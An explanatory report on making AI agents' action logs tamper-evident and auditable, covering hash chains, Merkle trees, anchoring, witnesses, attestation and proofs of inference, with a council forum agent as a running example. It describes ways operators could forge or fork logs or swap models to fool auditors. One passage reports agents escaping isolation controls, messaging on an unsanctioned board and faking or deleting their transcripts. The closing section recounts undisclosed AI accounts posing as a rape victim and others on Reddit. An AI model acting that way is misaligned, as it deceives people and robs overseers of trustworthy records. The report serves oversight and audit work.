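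Version 01 of Agent Audit Trail adds a required field stating whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. In a dispute, an entry that cited rule 2 before the agent hid the post would be better evidence than one written after the complaint, when someone could have searched for a rule that fitted. But the operator's own software fills in this field, so the claim needs support from an outside timestamp. Sharif requires the software to write the entry in advance when a check blocks a decision or the agent refers it to a person. High-risk systems must also write an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. The council's agent is not high-risk, so it could follow the format and still write its entry for post 212 afterwards.

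A more serious weakness for this purpose is that AIVS's hashes protect only part of each entry. Each hash covers the entry's number, session, type of action, tool, cost and time, and the previous entry's hash. Stone leaves out the inputs, outputs and errors on purpose, so that operators can shorten outputs and black out passwords. For the fifth action, the hash would protect the record that the agent used its hiding tool at 13:26, but not the inputs, which include the post's number, its text and the rule. The council could replace the post's text with a real insult, and the verification program supplied with the log would still report that the record was "intact and unmodified".

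Agent Audit Trail hashes the whole entry, and software that reads the format should preserve details it does not recognise. The council could therefore add the declared role, the rule version and a link to any appeal, and the hash would protect them too. With AIVS, the council would have to change what the hash covers to get the same protection.

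## How a log is made tamper-evident

The agent's log entry for the fifth post cites rule 2, on insults. Suppose an officer realises after the complaint that this rule may not protect Calder Homes, and changes the entry to cite rule 3, on advertising, because the post at least names a company. The council controls the computer that stores the log, so no software can stop the officer. But the log can be built so that an auditor who arrives a month later will notice the change.

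### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, each entry stores the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers both its contents and that stored hash. A change to one entry therefore affects every later hash.

A toy formula lets readers check this by hand. It turns each entry into a number by taking the entry's time without the colon and adding the number of the rule it cites, or 0 if it cites none. The fifth entry, at 13:26 under rule 2, becomes 1326 + 2 = 1328. The formula then computes the entry's hash by multiplying the previous entry's hash by 3, adding the entry's number and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so 0 takes the place of the previous hash.

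| Entry | Number | Stored hash of previous entry | Own hash | Own hash if entry 5 cites rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 913 | 800 | 313 | 313 |
| 3 | 1043 | 313 | 982 | 982 |
| 4 | 1200 | 982 | 146 | 146 |
| 5 | 1328 | 146 | 766 | 767 |
| 6 | 1507 | 766 | 805 | 808 |
| 7 | 1630 | 805 | 045 | 054 |
| 8 | 1800 | 045 | 935 | 962 |

If the officer changes only the rule, the auditor computes 767 as the hash of entry 5 and finds that entry 6 still stores 766. The officer can correct entry 6, but this changes its own hash from 805 to 808, so entry 7 now stores the wrong hash. The officer has to correct every later entry too, and the final hash becomes 962 instead of 935.

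The last entry, entry 8, is less protected than the others because no later entry stores its hash. The officer could rewrite or delete it without visibly breaking the chain.

The toy formula also lets someone hide one change by making another, which a real hash function must prevent. The officer could change entry 5 to cite rule 3 and move the time of entry 6 from 15:05 to 15:02. The number for entry 6 would then fall to 1504, its hash would again be 805, and entries 7 and 8 would need no changes. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

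Any change to a log's text changes its hash, so harmless differences can look like tampering. If the council's software exports the log with the time in a different format, such as "1:26 pm", or with the fields in another order, the hash changes even though the entry still means the same thing. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, therefore treats a fixed way of writing each entry as a security requirement. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder uses a binary format that allows only one order for the fields and one way to write each number.

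### Who can rebuild the chain

A hash chain catches only careless forgers, because the formula is public and involves no secret. The officer has all eight entries and can change the rule, recompute the last four hashes and give the auditor a log that ends in 962. This log will pass every check, and the auditor has no reason to expect it to end in 935. Forging a long log is hardly more work. Recording one chained entry took about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) on the computer that Bindschaedler and colleagues used for their tests. At that speed, an operator could rebuild 100,000 entries in about five seconds.

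If the council emailed the number 935 to the writer of the fifth post on Tuesday evening, the officer can still rewrite the log, but the writer can prove that the log the auditor received is not the one that existed on Tuesday. A chain without a secret key can provide evidence that its holder changed it only once someone else has one of its hashes.

More elaborate designs have the same problem. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records what AI agents do on a personal computer. It protects the record from the agents, but Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could edit the stored data and rebuild the record to match. Brömme makes the same point about organisations. If the log and its safeguards are all in the operator's own systems, an auditor still has to trust the operator.

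A secret key helps in some cases. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, wanted to protect the existing log on a machine that an attacker might later capture. Their method, which they had also described in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, works as follows:

1. The machine shares a starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere.
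2. It uses the key to compute a code for the first entry.
3. It replaces the key with a hash of the key, destroys the old key, and uses the new one for the next entry.

An attacker who takes over after the fifth entry finds only the key for the sixth. Nobody can reverse the hash, so the attacker can't recover the earlier keys or forge codes for the first five entries. The trusted computer knows the starting key, so it can work out all the others and check the whole log. The attacker can still delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect this at its next check. Entries written after the takeover have no protection, because the attacker controls what the machine writes.

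This method protects well against an intruder but poorly against the machine's owner. A dishonest council could keep a copy of the starting key and use it to forge any entry. To rule this out, the council would have to give up control of the key, just as it has to hand over a hash of the unkeyed chain.

The agent itself could also forge the log. Brömme cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during internal security tests and reached outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They also documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete transcripts of their actions. Even an honest operator therefore has reason to store hashes where its agents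 can't reach them.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Hash chains are also inconvenient for the auditor. To prove that entry 5 belongs to a chain ending in 935, the council has to supply data for every later entry. That is easy with eight entries, but Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that such a proof might take 800 megabytes in a log of 80 million events. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

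They achieved this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. The bottom row of the tree for Tuesday contains the hashes of the eight entries, and each hash above it covers the two below, joined end to end:

```
                     root (1-8)
               /                    \
            1-4                      5-8
          /     \                  /     \
       1-2       3-4            5-6       7-8
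      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     1     2   3     4        5     6   7     8
```

The root at the top depends on every entry. Suppose the council published this root on Tuesday evening. To prove later that entry 5 was in the log, it gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: 6, 7-8 and 1-4. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Hash entry 5.
2. Join the result to hash 6 and hash the pair, which gives 5-6.
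3. Join that to hash 7-8 and hash the pair, which gives 5-8.
4. Put hash 1-4 in front and hash the pair, which gives the root.

If the result matches the published root, the entry is genuine. Changing the entry to cite rule 3 would change its hash, and therefore hashes 5-6, 5-8 and the root. The officer has no practical way to hide the change by supplying false hashes.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ = 8, and a million need about twenty because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for one entry in a million is 640 bytes. Zhang reports a proof of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

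The auditor can also check entry 5 without reading the resident's phone number in entry 2, although deciding which entries an auditor should see is a separate problem.

A Merkle tree can also show that a log has only grown, through a consistency proof. Suppose the council published a root at noon, after four entries, and another in the evening, after eight. The noon root is the hash labelled 1-4 in the drawing. The council supplies the hash 5-8, and the auditor hashes the two together and compares the result with the evening root. A match proves that the first four entries are still in place and unchanged. The proof takes more hashes for some earlier log sizes, such as three entries, but never more than 21 for a log of a million.

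The best-known logs of this kind record the certificates that browsers use to check that a site is genuine. Attackers who broke into the company DigiNotar obtained hundreds of false certificates. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) later proposed that the companies that issue certificates should enter them in public logs, where the owner of a website could spot a certificate that they never requested. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie et al., 2021) has since replaced the original text, but the method is still based on Merkle trees.

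In the 2013 design, the software puts a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of a joined pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The designs also differ in how they handle logs that do not fill the bottom row of the tree. The Agent Flight Recorder repeats the last hash until the tree is full, so seven entries would give the same root as those seven followed by a second copy of the last. An auditor would have to check the entries' sequence numbers to tell the two logs apart.

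### Linking the days and anchoring the log

An agent that runs for months needs more than one tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues close a tree after a fixed number of entries and link its root to the one before:

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})

Here M_t is the root of the Merkle tree for batch t, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the values end to end. R_t is the batch root, which covers this batch and all earlier ones. For the first batch, the software uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier batch root.

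If the council closes a batch every evening, Monday is batch 0 and its batch root is R₀. Tuesday's is R₁ = H(M₁ || R₀), and Wednesday's is R₂ = H(M₂ || R₁). If the council publishes R₂ and later claims that the agent was switched off on Tuesday, the auditor would have to compute Wednesday's root from R₀ without R₁, and the result would not match R₂. Publishing R₂ therefore commits the council to all three batches, even if it published nothing on Tuesday.

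The council should place the batch root with an outside party as an anchor. The root is only 32 bytes long and reveals none of the posts. The officer can still change the rule in entry 5 and recompute every hash in the council's files, but Tuesday's batch root will then no longer match the anchored copy.

As Brömme explains, an anchor shows that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. Like a signature, it does not show that the record was true, and it can't reveal an action that was never logged.

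The timing of anchors also matters. Suppose the writer complains at 14:10 and the council anchors the log at 18:05. The officer has almost four hours to change entry 5 before the anchor fixes it. With hourly anchors, the one at 14:00 would have fixed the entry before the complaint arrived. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator may delay an anchor on purpose, so someone outside has to watch for missing ones. The council could include the schedule in its declaration, so that a late anchor would be a breach anyone could see.

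### Two logs for two audiences

A cleverer council could prepare for the audit by keeping two logs from Tuesday afternoon onwards, one for residents and one for the auditor. The first four entries are the same in both, but entry 5 cites rule 2 in the residents' log and rule 3 in the auditor's. The final toy hash is therefore 935 for the residents' log and 962 for the auditor's. On Tuesday evening, the council sends 935 to the writer of the post and 962 to the auditor. A month later, each receives a log that is internally consistent and matches the hash they were sent.

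Neither could detect this fork alone, but if they compare the hashes, they will see that the council gave them different logs. If the council signed both hashes, it can't claim that somebody else made one up. Laurie and colleagues call two conflicting signed roots for the same log "cryptographic proof of that log's misbehavior".

The comparison also works if the two people received their hashes at different times. If the writer has a Merkle root from 15:10, after six entries, and the auditor has one from the evening, after eight, they can ask the council for a consistency proof. The council can't produce one, because entry 5 in the auditor's log differs from entry 5 in the writer's.

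This depends on people comparing hashes. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's keeper is completely untrustworthy, and they require at least one incorruptible auditor and a way for auditors to pool what they have received. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and other users of certificate logs to exchange signed roots with each other, which they called gossip. Ten years later, Hicks (2023) found in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency systems, that gossip was not widespread.

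An alternative is to give the job to witnesses, which are outside services that sign a new root only after checking a consistency proof against the last root they signed for that log. A witness stores just one root per log, so it takes few resources to run. A witness that had signed the residents' version on Tuesday would refuse to sign the auditor's version. However, witnesses do not examine what the entries contain, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out, so they would not detect it if the agent had hidden every post by mistake.

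A dishonest operator might show two conflicting logs to different witnesses, so one witness's signature may not be enough. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes an online directory of encryption keys whose users accept a root only if at least two of three named witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs of these witnesses share at least one member, so to get both logs accepted, the operator would need a witness willing to sign both.

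This example has a weakness, however, because Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the three witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, it could sign both logs with its own witness and send one log to each of the other two. Each outside witness would receive a consistent history, and both logs would have two signatures. That is acceptable in a demonstration, but the council in the planning forum should not run any of the witnesses for its own log.

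Larger groups can fail in a similar way. If users accept signatures from three of ten witnesses, the council could get three witnesses to sign one log and three others to sign another. Valsorda's solution is to regularly give the log's monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten. Eight and three add up to more than ten, so at least one witness must have signed both what the users saw and what the monitors saw.

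Public witnesses already exist, and Valsorda added the directory to a shared list that several of them follow. The council could try to add its log too. But the infrastructure is young. Transparency.dev reports 15 dedicated witness devices, all from one team, TrustFabric, with custodians around the world. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that Valsorda's own witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs".

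Witnesses for agents' logs are still at the proposal stage. *The Agent Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026), an internet draft with no official standing, suggests logs that witnesses countersign. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes using a witnessed log to publish receipts from the services an agent contacts, so that the agent's operator does not write the evidence.

### Where to put the anchor

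Bindschaedler and colleagues compare four kinds of anchor. With a signed digest, the operator signs the batch root and sends it to the other parties. A timestamping authority returns a signed statement of when it received a hash. A transparency log is a public log like those used for certificates. A public blockchain is a record that many computers maintain under rules that make old entries very hard to change. Their comparison does not include the last column of this table.

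| Anchor | What an auditor must trust | Cost per entry | What the parties must agree on first | Does it expose two logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The operator's signing key | Negligible | Whose key counts | Only if recipients compare |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Low | Which authority | No |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Low | Which log | Yes, if witnesses or users compare its roots |
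| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running | Medium | Nothing, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues | Yes, if the operator's account is known |

A timestamp alone does not expose a fork because the authority certifies any hash it receives. The council could have both 935 and 962 stamped on Tuesday evening and later present whichever suited it, with a genuine stamp either way. It could likewise publish hashes of two prompts and reveal only the fair one. The declaration should therefore specify exactly where the council will place its anchors and allow only one per period.

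A blockchain needs a similar rule. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that its main advantage is that two organisations in a dispute do not have to agree in advance on whom to trust. But they add that an auditor must know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and suggest that the operator publish this in a signed statement. If that account posts two anchors for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

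Not everyone can check a blockchain independently, either. Hicks notes that the full records of Bitcoin and Ethereum, two of the largest blockchains, run to hundreds of gigabytes. Many users run lighter software that checks less and is less secure. The order of anchors may also be misleading, because a blockchain's operators can put the highest-paying transactions first.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain enough for an organisation's internal audits, without a blockchain, if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Where two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

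The planning forum probably does not need a blockchain either. The council could email its signed batch root every hour to the residents' association, a local newspaper and anyone else who asks. These recipients have different interests, and at least some would be happy to catch the council out. But people delete emails and forget to compare them, so Valsorda's warning that transparency logs are "useless without monitoring" applies here too. A witness network would compare the roots automatically, and the council could use both methods.

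### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

The most detailed measurements of these layers for AI agents come from Bindschaedler and colleagues. They generated an artificial log of 10,000 events, such as file changes, database queries and requests for human approval, and then tampered with it in four ways. They edited an event, deleted one, swapped the order of two, or created a fork. They tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in the log, eight spread through the middle and two at the very end. These are the shares they detected as they added the layers one by one:

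| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changed order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, which has no successor to store its hash. The 90% therefore means that the chain caught tampering at nine positions out of ten, not that it would miss a tenth of all tampering. It would miss a random edit to one of the 10,000 events only one time in 10,000, but it would always miss the deletion of the most recent event.

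The 90% detection rate also depends on whether the forger recomputes the later hashes after editing an event. The simulated forger evidently did not. If it had, the chain would have been consistent and the detection rate would have been 0%. The 100% rate for the Merkle tree likewise assumes that the original tree survives. Only the column with anchoring is reassuring against an operator who controls the whole log and rebuilds it.

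To test forks, Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded and anchored one version of the log, recorded a conflicting version with a separate recorder, and compared the second version with the anchors of the first. All ten forks produced mismatches. This was expected because different entries give different hashes, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. The test did not measure how often real auditors would obtain the right anchors and make the comparison.

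The extra work for the computer is small. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log, an increase of about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The paper describes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as what the system "adds", but these are totals. Closing a batch takes longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software has to build the tree and sign the anchor. The added time and storage wouldn't matter to an agent that takes eight actions a day, or even one that examines thousands of posts.

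Bindschaedler and colleagues project that anchoring 100,000 events, with one anchor for every 100 events, would cost $2.30 on a network that runs on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured how much computation 100 anchors used on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices. At these prices, a council that anchored its log every hour would pay about $20 a year on the cheaper network and about $60,000 on Ethereum. Fees fluctuate, but the choice of network clearly affects the cost more than the number of posts does.

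Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system on artificial events, apart from 38 from real coding agents that they used to check the speed measurements. None of the events came from an online discussion, and the tampering results come from a single run. Anchoring the log on a blockchain was the only tested setup that let a neutral outsider verify it, but the study compared this only with versions of the same system that had no anchor. It did not test a timestamping authority, a transparency log or signed digests that the operator had sent to other people. Any of these might have worked for a forum whose members had agreed on one beforehand.

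## Whether the log is complete and comes from the declared system

An anchored log can still omit an action or contain an entry that was false from the start. For example, an officer could have hidden the post about Calder Homes by hand and logged this as the agent's action. The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the log.

### Comparing the log with the forum

The easiest way to check the log is to compare it with the forum. Every public post by the agent's account should have a log entry with the same text and time, and every log entry for a post should match one on the forum. The log is incomplete if any post lacks an entry. If an entry has no matching post, someone has removed the post or it never appeared.

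On a small forum, a program can check every post against the log. On a large site that limits downloads, the auditor may have to take a random sample. If 2% of the agent's public posts are missing from the log, a random sample of 150 will include at least one of them with probability 1 - 0.98^150, or about 95%. If only 0.5% are missing, the probability falls to 53%, and the auditor needs 598 posts to get back to 95%.

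The auditor must sample posts from the forum, because a sample drawn from the log can't include posts missing from it. Finding every sampled post in the log is also weak evidence that any particular post outside the sample was logged. If one of 1,000 posts is unlogged, a sample of 150 has only a 15% chance of including it.

The comparison fails for actions that leave nothing in public view. Post 212, about Calder Homes, is no longer on the forum when the auditor arrives. If the residents' association had saved a copy of the thread every ten minutes, the post might appear in the 13:20 copy but not in the 13:30 copy. Someone must then have removed it in between, and if the agent did, the log should include the removal. But if an agent hides posts within seconds, they would usually be gone before the next copy is saved. The forum's numbering may still help, since a jump from 211 to 213 shows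 that a post is missing, though not who removed it.

Only the recipients see the agent's private messages. The auditor can ask participants to forward any they received, and one unlogged message would show that the log is incomplete. If nobody forwards an unlogged message, that is very weak evidence that the log is complete.

The software company that owns the platform could fill both gaps, because its servers should have a record of everything the agent's account did. This record is the best comparison available if the company will share it and has no reason to protect the council. But if the council secretly used a second account to run another agent that praised the Calder Homes plan as an ordinary resident, the auditor would not know to include that agent's posts, although their timing might reveal the connection.

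### The "Right to History" design

A designer can try to ensure that every action passes through the recorder, instead of looking for missing entries afterwards. Zhang's PunkGo takes this approach. It implements what the February 2026 paper calls the "Right to History", the principle that people should have a complete, verifiable record of everything AI agents do on their own hardware.

An agent submits each action to a small trusted program, the kernel. The kernel checks that the agent has permission and counts the action against a budget, which stops an agent from flooding the system. It then adds an entry to a Merkle tree and gives the agent a receipt with the entry's number and hash. The owner can require human approval for some kinds of action, and the kernel then logs both the request and the answer.

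To test completeness, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of which the agent had no permission to take. The kernel recorded all 15 permitted actions and rejected the other five without logging them. Zhang left rejections out deliberately and notes that an operator could choose to log them. Omitting them is a poor default for a forum, because residents would want to know if the council's agent tried to ban someone without approval, even if the kernel stopped the attempt.

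The system is fast enough for a forum. Most actions took about a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the system handled around 400 a second. However, Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries because the software reloads all the tree's hashes whenever it adds an entry.

The main weakness is that the agent, not the kernel, runs commands and changes files, then reports the results. The kernel checks the report's format but not whether it is true. The 15 recorded actions therefore show that the kernel doesn't lose what agents submit, but not that agents submit everything they do. An agent with the forum password could post without reporting it to the kernel.

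The council could fix this by giving the password only to the recorder, which would write each entry and then publish the post itself. That would stop the agent from bypassing the recorder, but it would not stop an officer who kept a copy of the password or replaced the recorder with a modified one. The obvious remedy is to run the recorder on hardware that can attest to which software it is running, which Zhang leaves to future work.

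### What attestation proves

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which program was running. In a typical design it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in a chip and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. As the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software that loads. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The auditor sends the machine a random number.
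4. The chip signs the measurement together with that number.
5. The auditor checks the signature and the number, which prevents the council from reusing an old answer, and compares the measurement with the expected value.

The expected measurement should come from code the auditor has read. The council could publish the recorder's code and put the hash of the finished program in its declaration. The auditor could then build the program independently and check that the hashes match. If the code is secret, a matching measurement shows only that the same unknown program was running each time.

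Attestation can also restrict the forum password to the declared recorder. The noze company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design that Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched in 2025. In it, a security chip measures each stage of a machine's start-up, and a separate server releases secret keys only if the measurements match the expected values. If someone outside the council ran such a server and set the forum password, an officer using a modified recorder could not get the password.

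The auditor still has to trust the chip. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation relies on the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. According to noze, Nvidia explicitly excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 chip's protection. This exclusion matters because the council has physical access to the machine, which is in its own building.

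Attestation also covers only the machine that signs. If the council's recorder sends each post to a commercial language model over the internet, the measurement provides no information about that model.

### Running the prompt again

To check whether the declared model wrote Tuesday's summary, an auditor could give the same prompt to the same model and compare the results. They will often differ even if the council is honest, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and the software usually picks one at random. The log can include the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, so that the auditor can reproduce those choices.

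Rounding is harder to deal with. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of additions still affects the result, and a server may change the order depending on how busy it is. A tiny difference can decide a near tie between two words, and the rest of the text then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different outputs.

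The paper's own method, Token-DiFR, tolerates these differences. The auditor feeds the logged prompt and the published text into a trusted copy of the model, then checks which token the copy would have generated at each position, given the preceding text and the same seed. With an honest provider, more than 98% of the tokens match. The auditor averages the size of the mismatches and compares that average with the range measured on honest providers' machines.

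In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect that a provider had compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to save money, with a score above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which makes the output more random, was much harder to detect. Detecting the change took up to a few thousand tokens with one model. With another, the results were less clear when the honest machines used different hardware.

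A day or two of the council's summaries could therefore reveal that it had swapped the model on Monday night. The log would have to include the full prompt and the seed as well as the text, and the auditor would need the model's weights, the numbers that define it. This limits the method to open-weight models, which anyone can download. A mismatch can also result from a bug rather than dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues mention one that for weeks stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the likeliest tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in replies to English prompts.

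Another approach is to log a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no mistakes in its own tests, which included changes of model, prompt and numerical precision. But Karvonen and colleagues report that its threshold misses small changes such as compression. More fundamentally, they point out that a provider can write any text, run it through the model and get a valid fingerprint, so an officer could write the whole summary by hand and still pass.

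### Asking a service which model it runs

Many of the strongest models are closed, so an auditor can't run a trusted copy. The provider could sign a receipt naming the model, but Song notes that the receipt would come from the party whose cheating it is supposed to rule out. The auditor can instead send questions to the provider's service and compare the answers statistically with what the declared model should give.

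*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might substitute, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family or a retrained version. A useful test should detect these substitutions without flagging honest providers, who may run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore calibrates its test on a range of legitimate setups. The test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest services tested, and it could detect a provider that used another model for 10% of replies. This took a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes on a graphics processor.

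*KBF* (2026) takes its reference fingerprint from a commercial service instead of a local copy of the model, so an auditor without the weights could use such a test. The auditor would have to trust that the provider was honest when it supplied the reference. The experiments covered 16 services from eight model families.

A provider that substitutes another model for the declared one can try to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that the provider may recognise specially constructed audit questions and send only those to the genuine model, or mix several models to make the substitution harder to spot. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also describes tests based only on output or style as fragile against realistic substitutions.

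In the planning forum, these tests would help the council more than the writer of the hidden post. The council could use them to check whether its supplier is delivering the right model today, but the writer could not learn from them which model the agent used last Tuesday, or whether it used that supplier at all.

### Proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs can establish whether a particular text came from the declared system. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic method, in which a provider publishes a commitment to its model, similar to the hash of a hidden prompt, and then proves that each response came from that model. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. To avoid the rounding problem, most of these proof systems first convert the model into a version that calculates with whole numbers.

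Three systems from November 2026 give an idea of the cost. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve, a prototype (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers whole replies from open-weight models. Song's FlashProve-Next is for closed services and checks a random sample of the calculations.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
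|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token after a text of 1,024 tokens | A whole reply, including the random choices | A sample of the calculations behind a reply |
| Time to prove | 223 seconds for a batch of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds |
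| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | About 19 seconds | About 10 milliseconds |
| Source | Pogorelec; Solberg | Solberg | Song |

Producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the text. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable with Qwen2.5-32B. That may still be affordable for a small agent. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proofs for the council's three summaries would cost about 19 cents a day and need about 400 MiB of storage. If the agent also examined 500 posts a day and each needed a proof of that size, the bill would be $32 a day.

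FlashProve's default proof would not be enough for a summary. Solberg points out that it does not check random choices and that it accepts a reply someone has cut short as complete. FlashProve also has an option that checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable avoids these problems, but the council would have to run the whole-number version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The declaration would have to name the whole-number version, since it might judge a borderline insult differently from the original.

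FlashProve-Next is the most relevant to a council with a secret prompt. Its proofs cover the hidden prompt, so they could provide evidence that the agent used it, which a published hash does not. But at the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That would be more than enough to rewrite a summary in Calder Homes's favour. Lowering the limit to 10% would require roughly 6.6 times as much computation per proof, by Song's estimate.

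Lighter methods are faster but provide less certainty. For a 7-billion-weight model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the calculation and about 12 milliseconds to check a sample of it. The older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's calculation in full. The faster method depends on different models leaving distinguishable traces. *Maverick* (2026) lets a client check an open-weight model's output as it arrives, with only 3.3 GB of stored data for a model of about 400 GB. Here the client is the council, which can use the method to check its supplier, but residents still have to trust the council.

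The council could still cheat even with a perfect proof. It could generate twenty summaries with different seeds, publish the one most favorable to Calder Homes and attach a valid proof. To prevent this, the declaration could set a rule that determines the seed, such as a hash of the date and a public lottery result, and allow one attempt per summary. The council could also leave critical posts out of the prompt. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the prompt with the forum.

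### What volunteers can check today

A volunteer community can start by comparing the operator's log with the public record. It needs a program that saves copies of the discussion every few minutes, and a log from the operator that includes hashes of the posts. Members can then look for posts with no log entry and gaps in the log's numbering, and ask each other for copies of private messages. None of this requires cryptographic expertise, but they have to start before there is a dispute.

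If the agent uses a small open-weight model, a member with a suitable graphics card can also re-run its prompts. Karvonen and colleagues have published their code and tested a simple version of this check on outside providers of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. They turned off random sampling, so they did not need a shared seed. For larger models, the community would probably have to rent a computer. Statistical identity tests also cost little if members can query the same service as the agent.

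Attestation and proofs of inference depend on the operator. Volunteers could check one of Solberg's proofs on an ordinary processor, but producing it took a GPU with 96 GB of memory, and FlashProve's prover needs an 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory. Few operators of forum agents are likely to have such equipment. A community that decides which agents to admit could reasonably ask for something easier to provide: an open-weight model run with random choice switched off, and a log of every prompt in full.

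## What can be learned about agents that keep no log

An operator who wants to hide an agent will not share its log. An auditor can still read the agent's public posts, and may later get an admission from the operator or records from a company whose service the agent used. But the operator or company decides how much to disclose, which limits what the auditor can conclude.

### The Zurich experiment

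From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary that the researchers circulated without their names, describes how the accounts worked:

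1. Software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about recent events.
2. It randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas imitated the forum's style.
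3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the winner in a knockout tournament.
4. One of the accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay.

The forum bans undisclosed AI content and bots. CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the announcement that revealed the experiment, says the moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. It lists some of the identities the accounts adopted, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

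The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it. After it ended, they sent the moderators a description, a draft of the results and a list of accounts. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and told the forum on 26 April 2025. According to the researchers, no user had suggested that an AI might have written the comments. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but thirteen were still active. The moderators do not say whether Reddit knew that the accounts it removed were automated.

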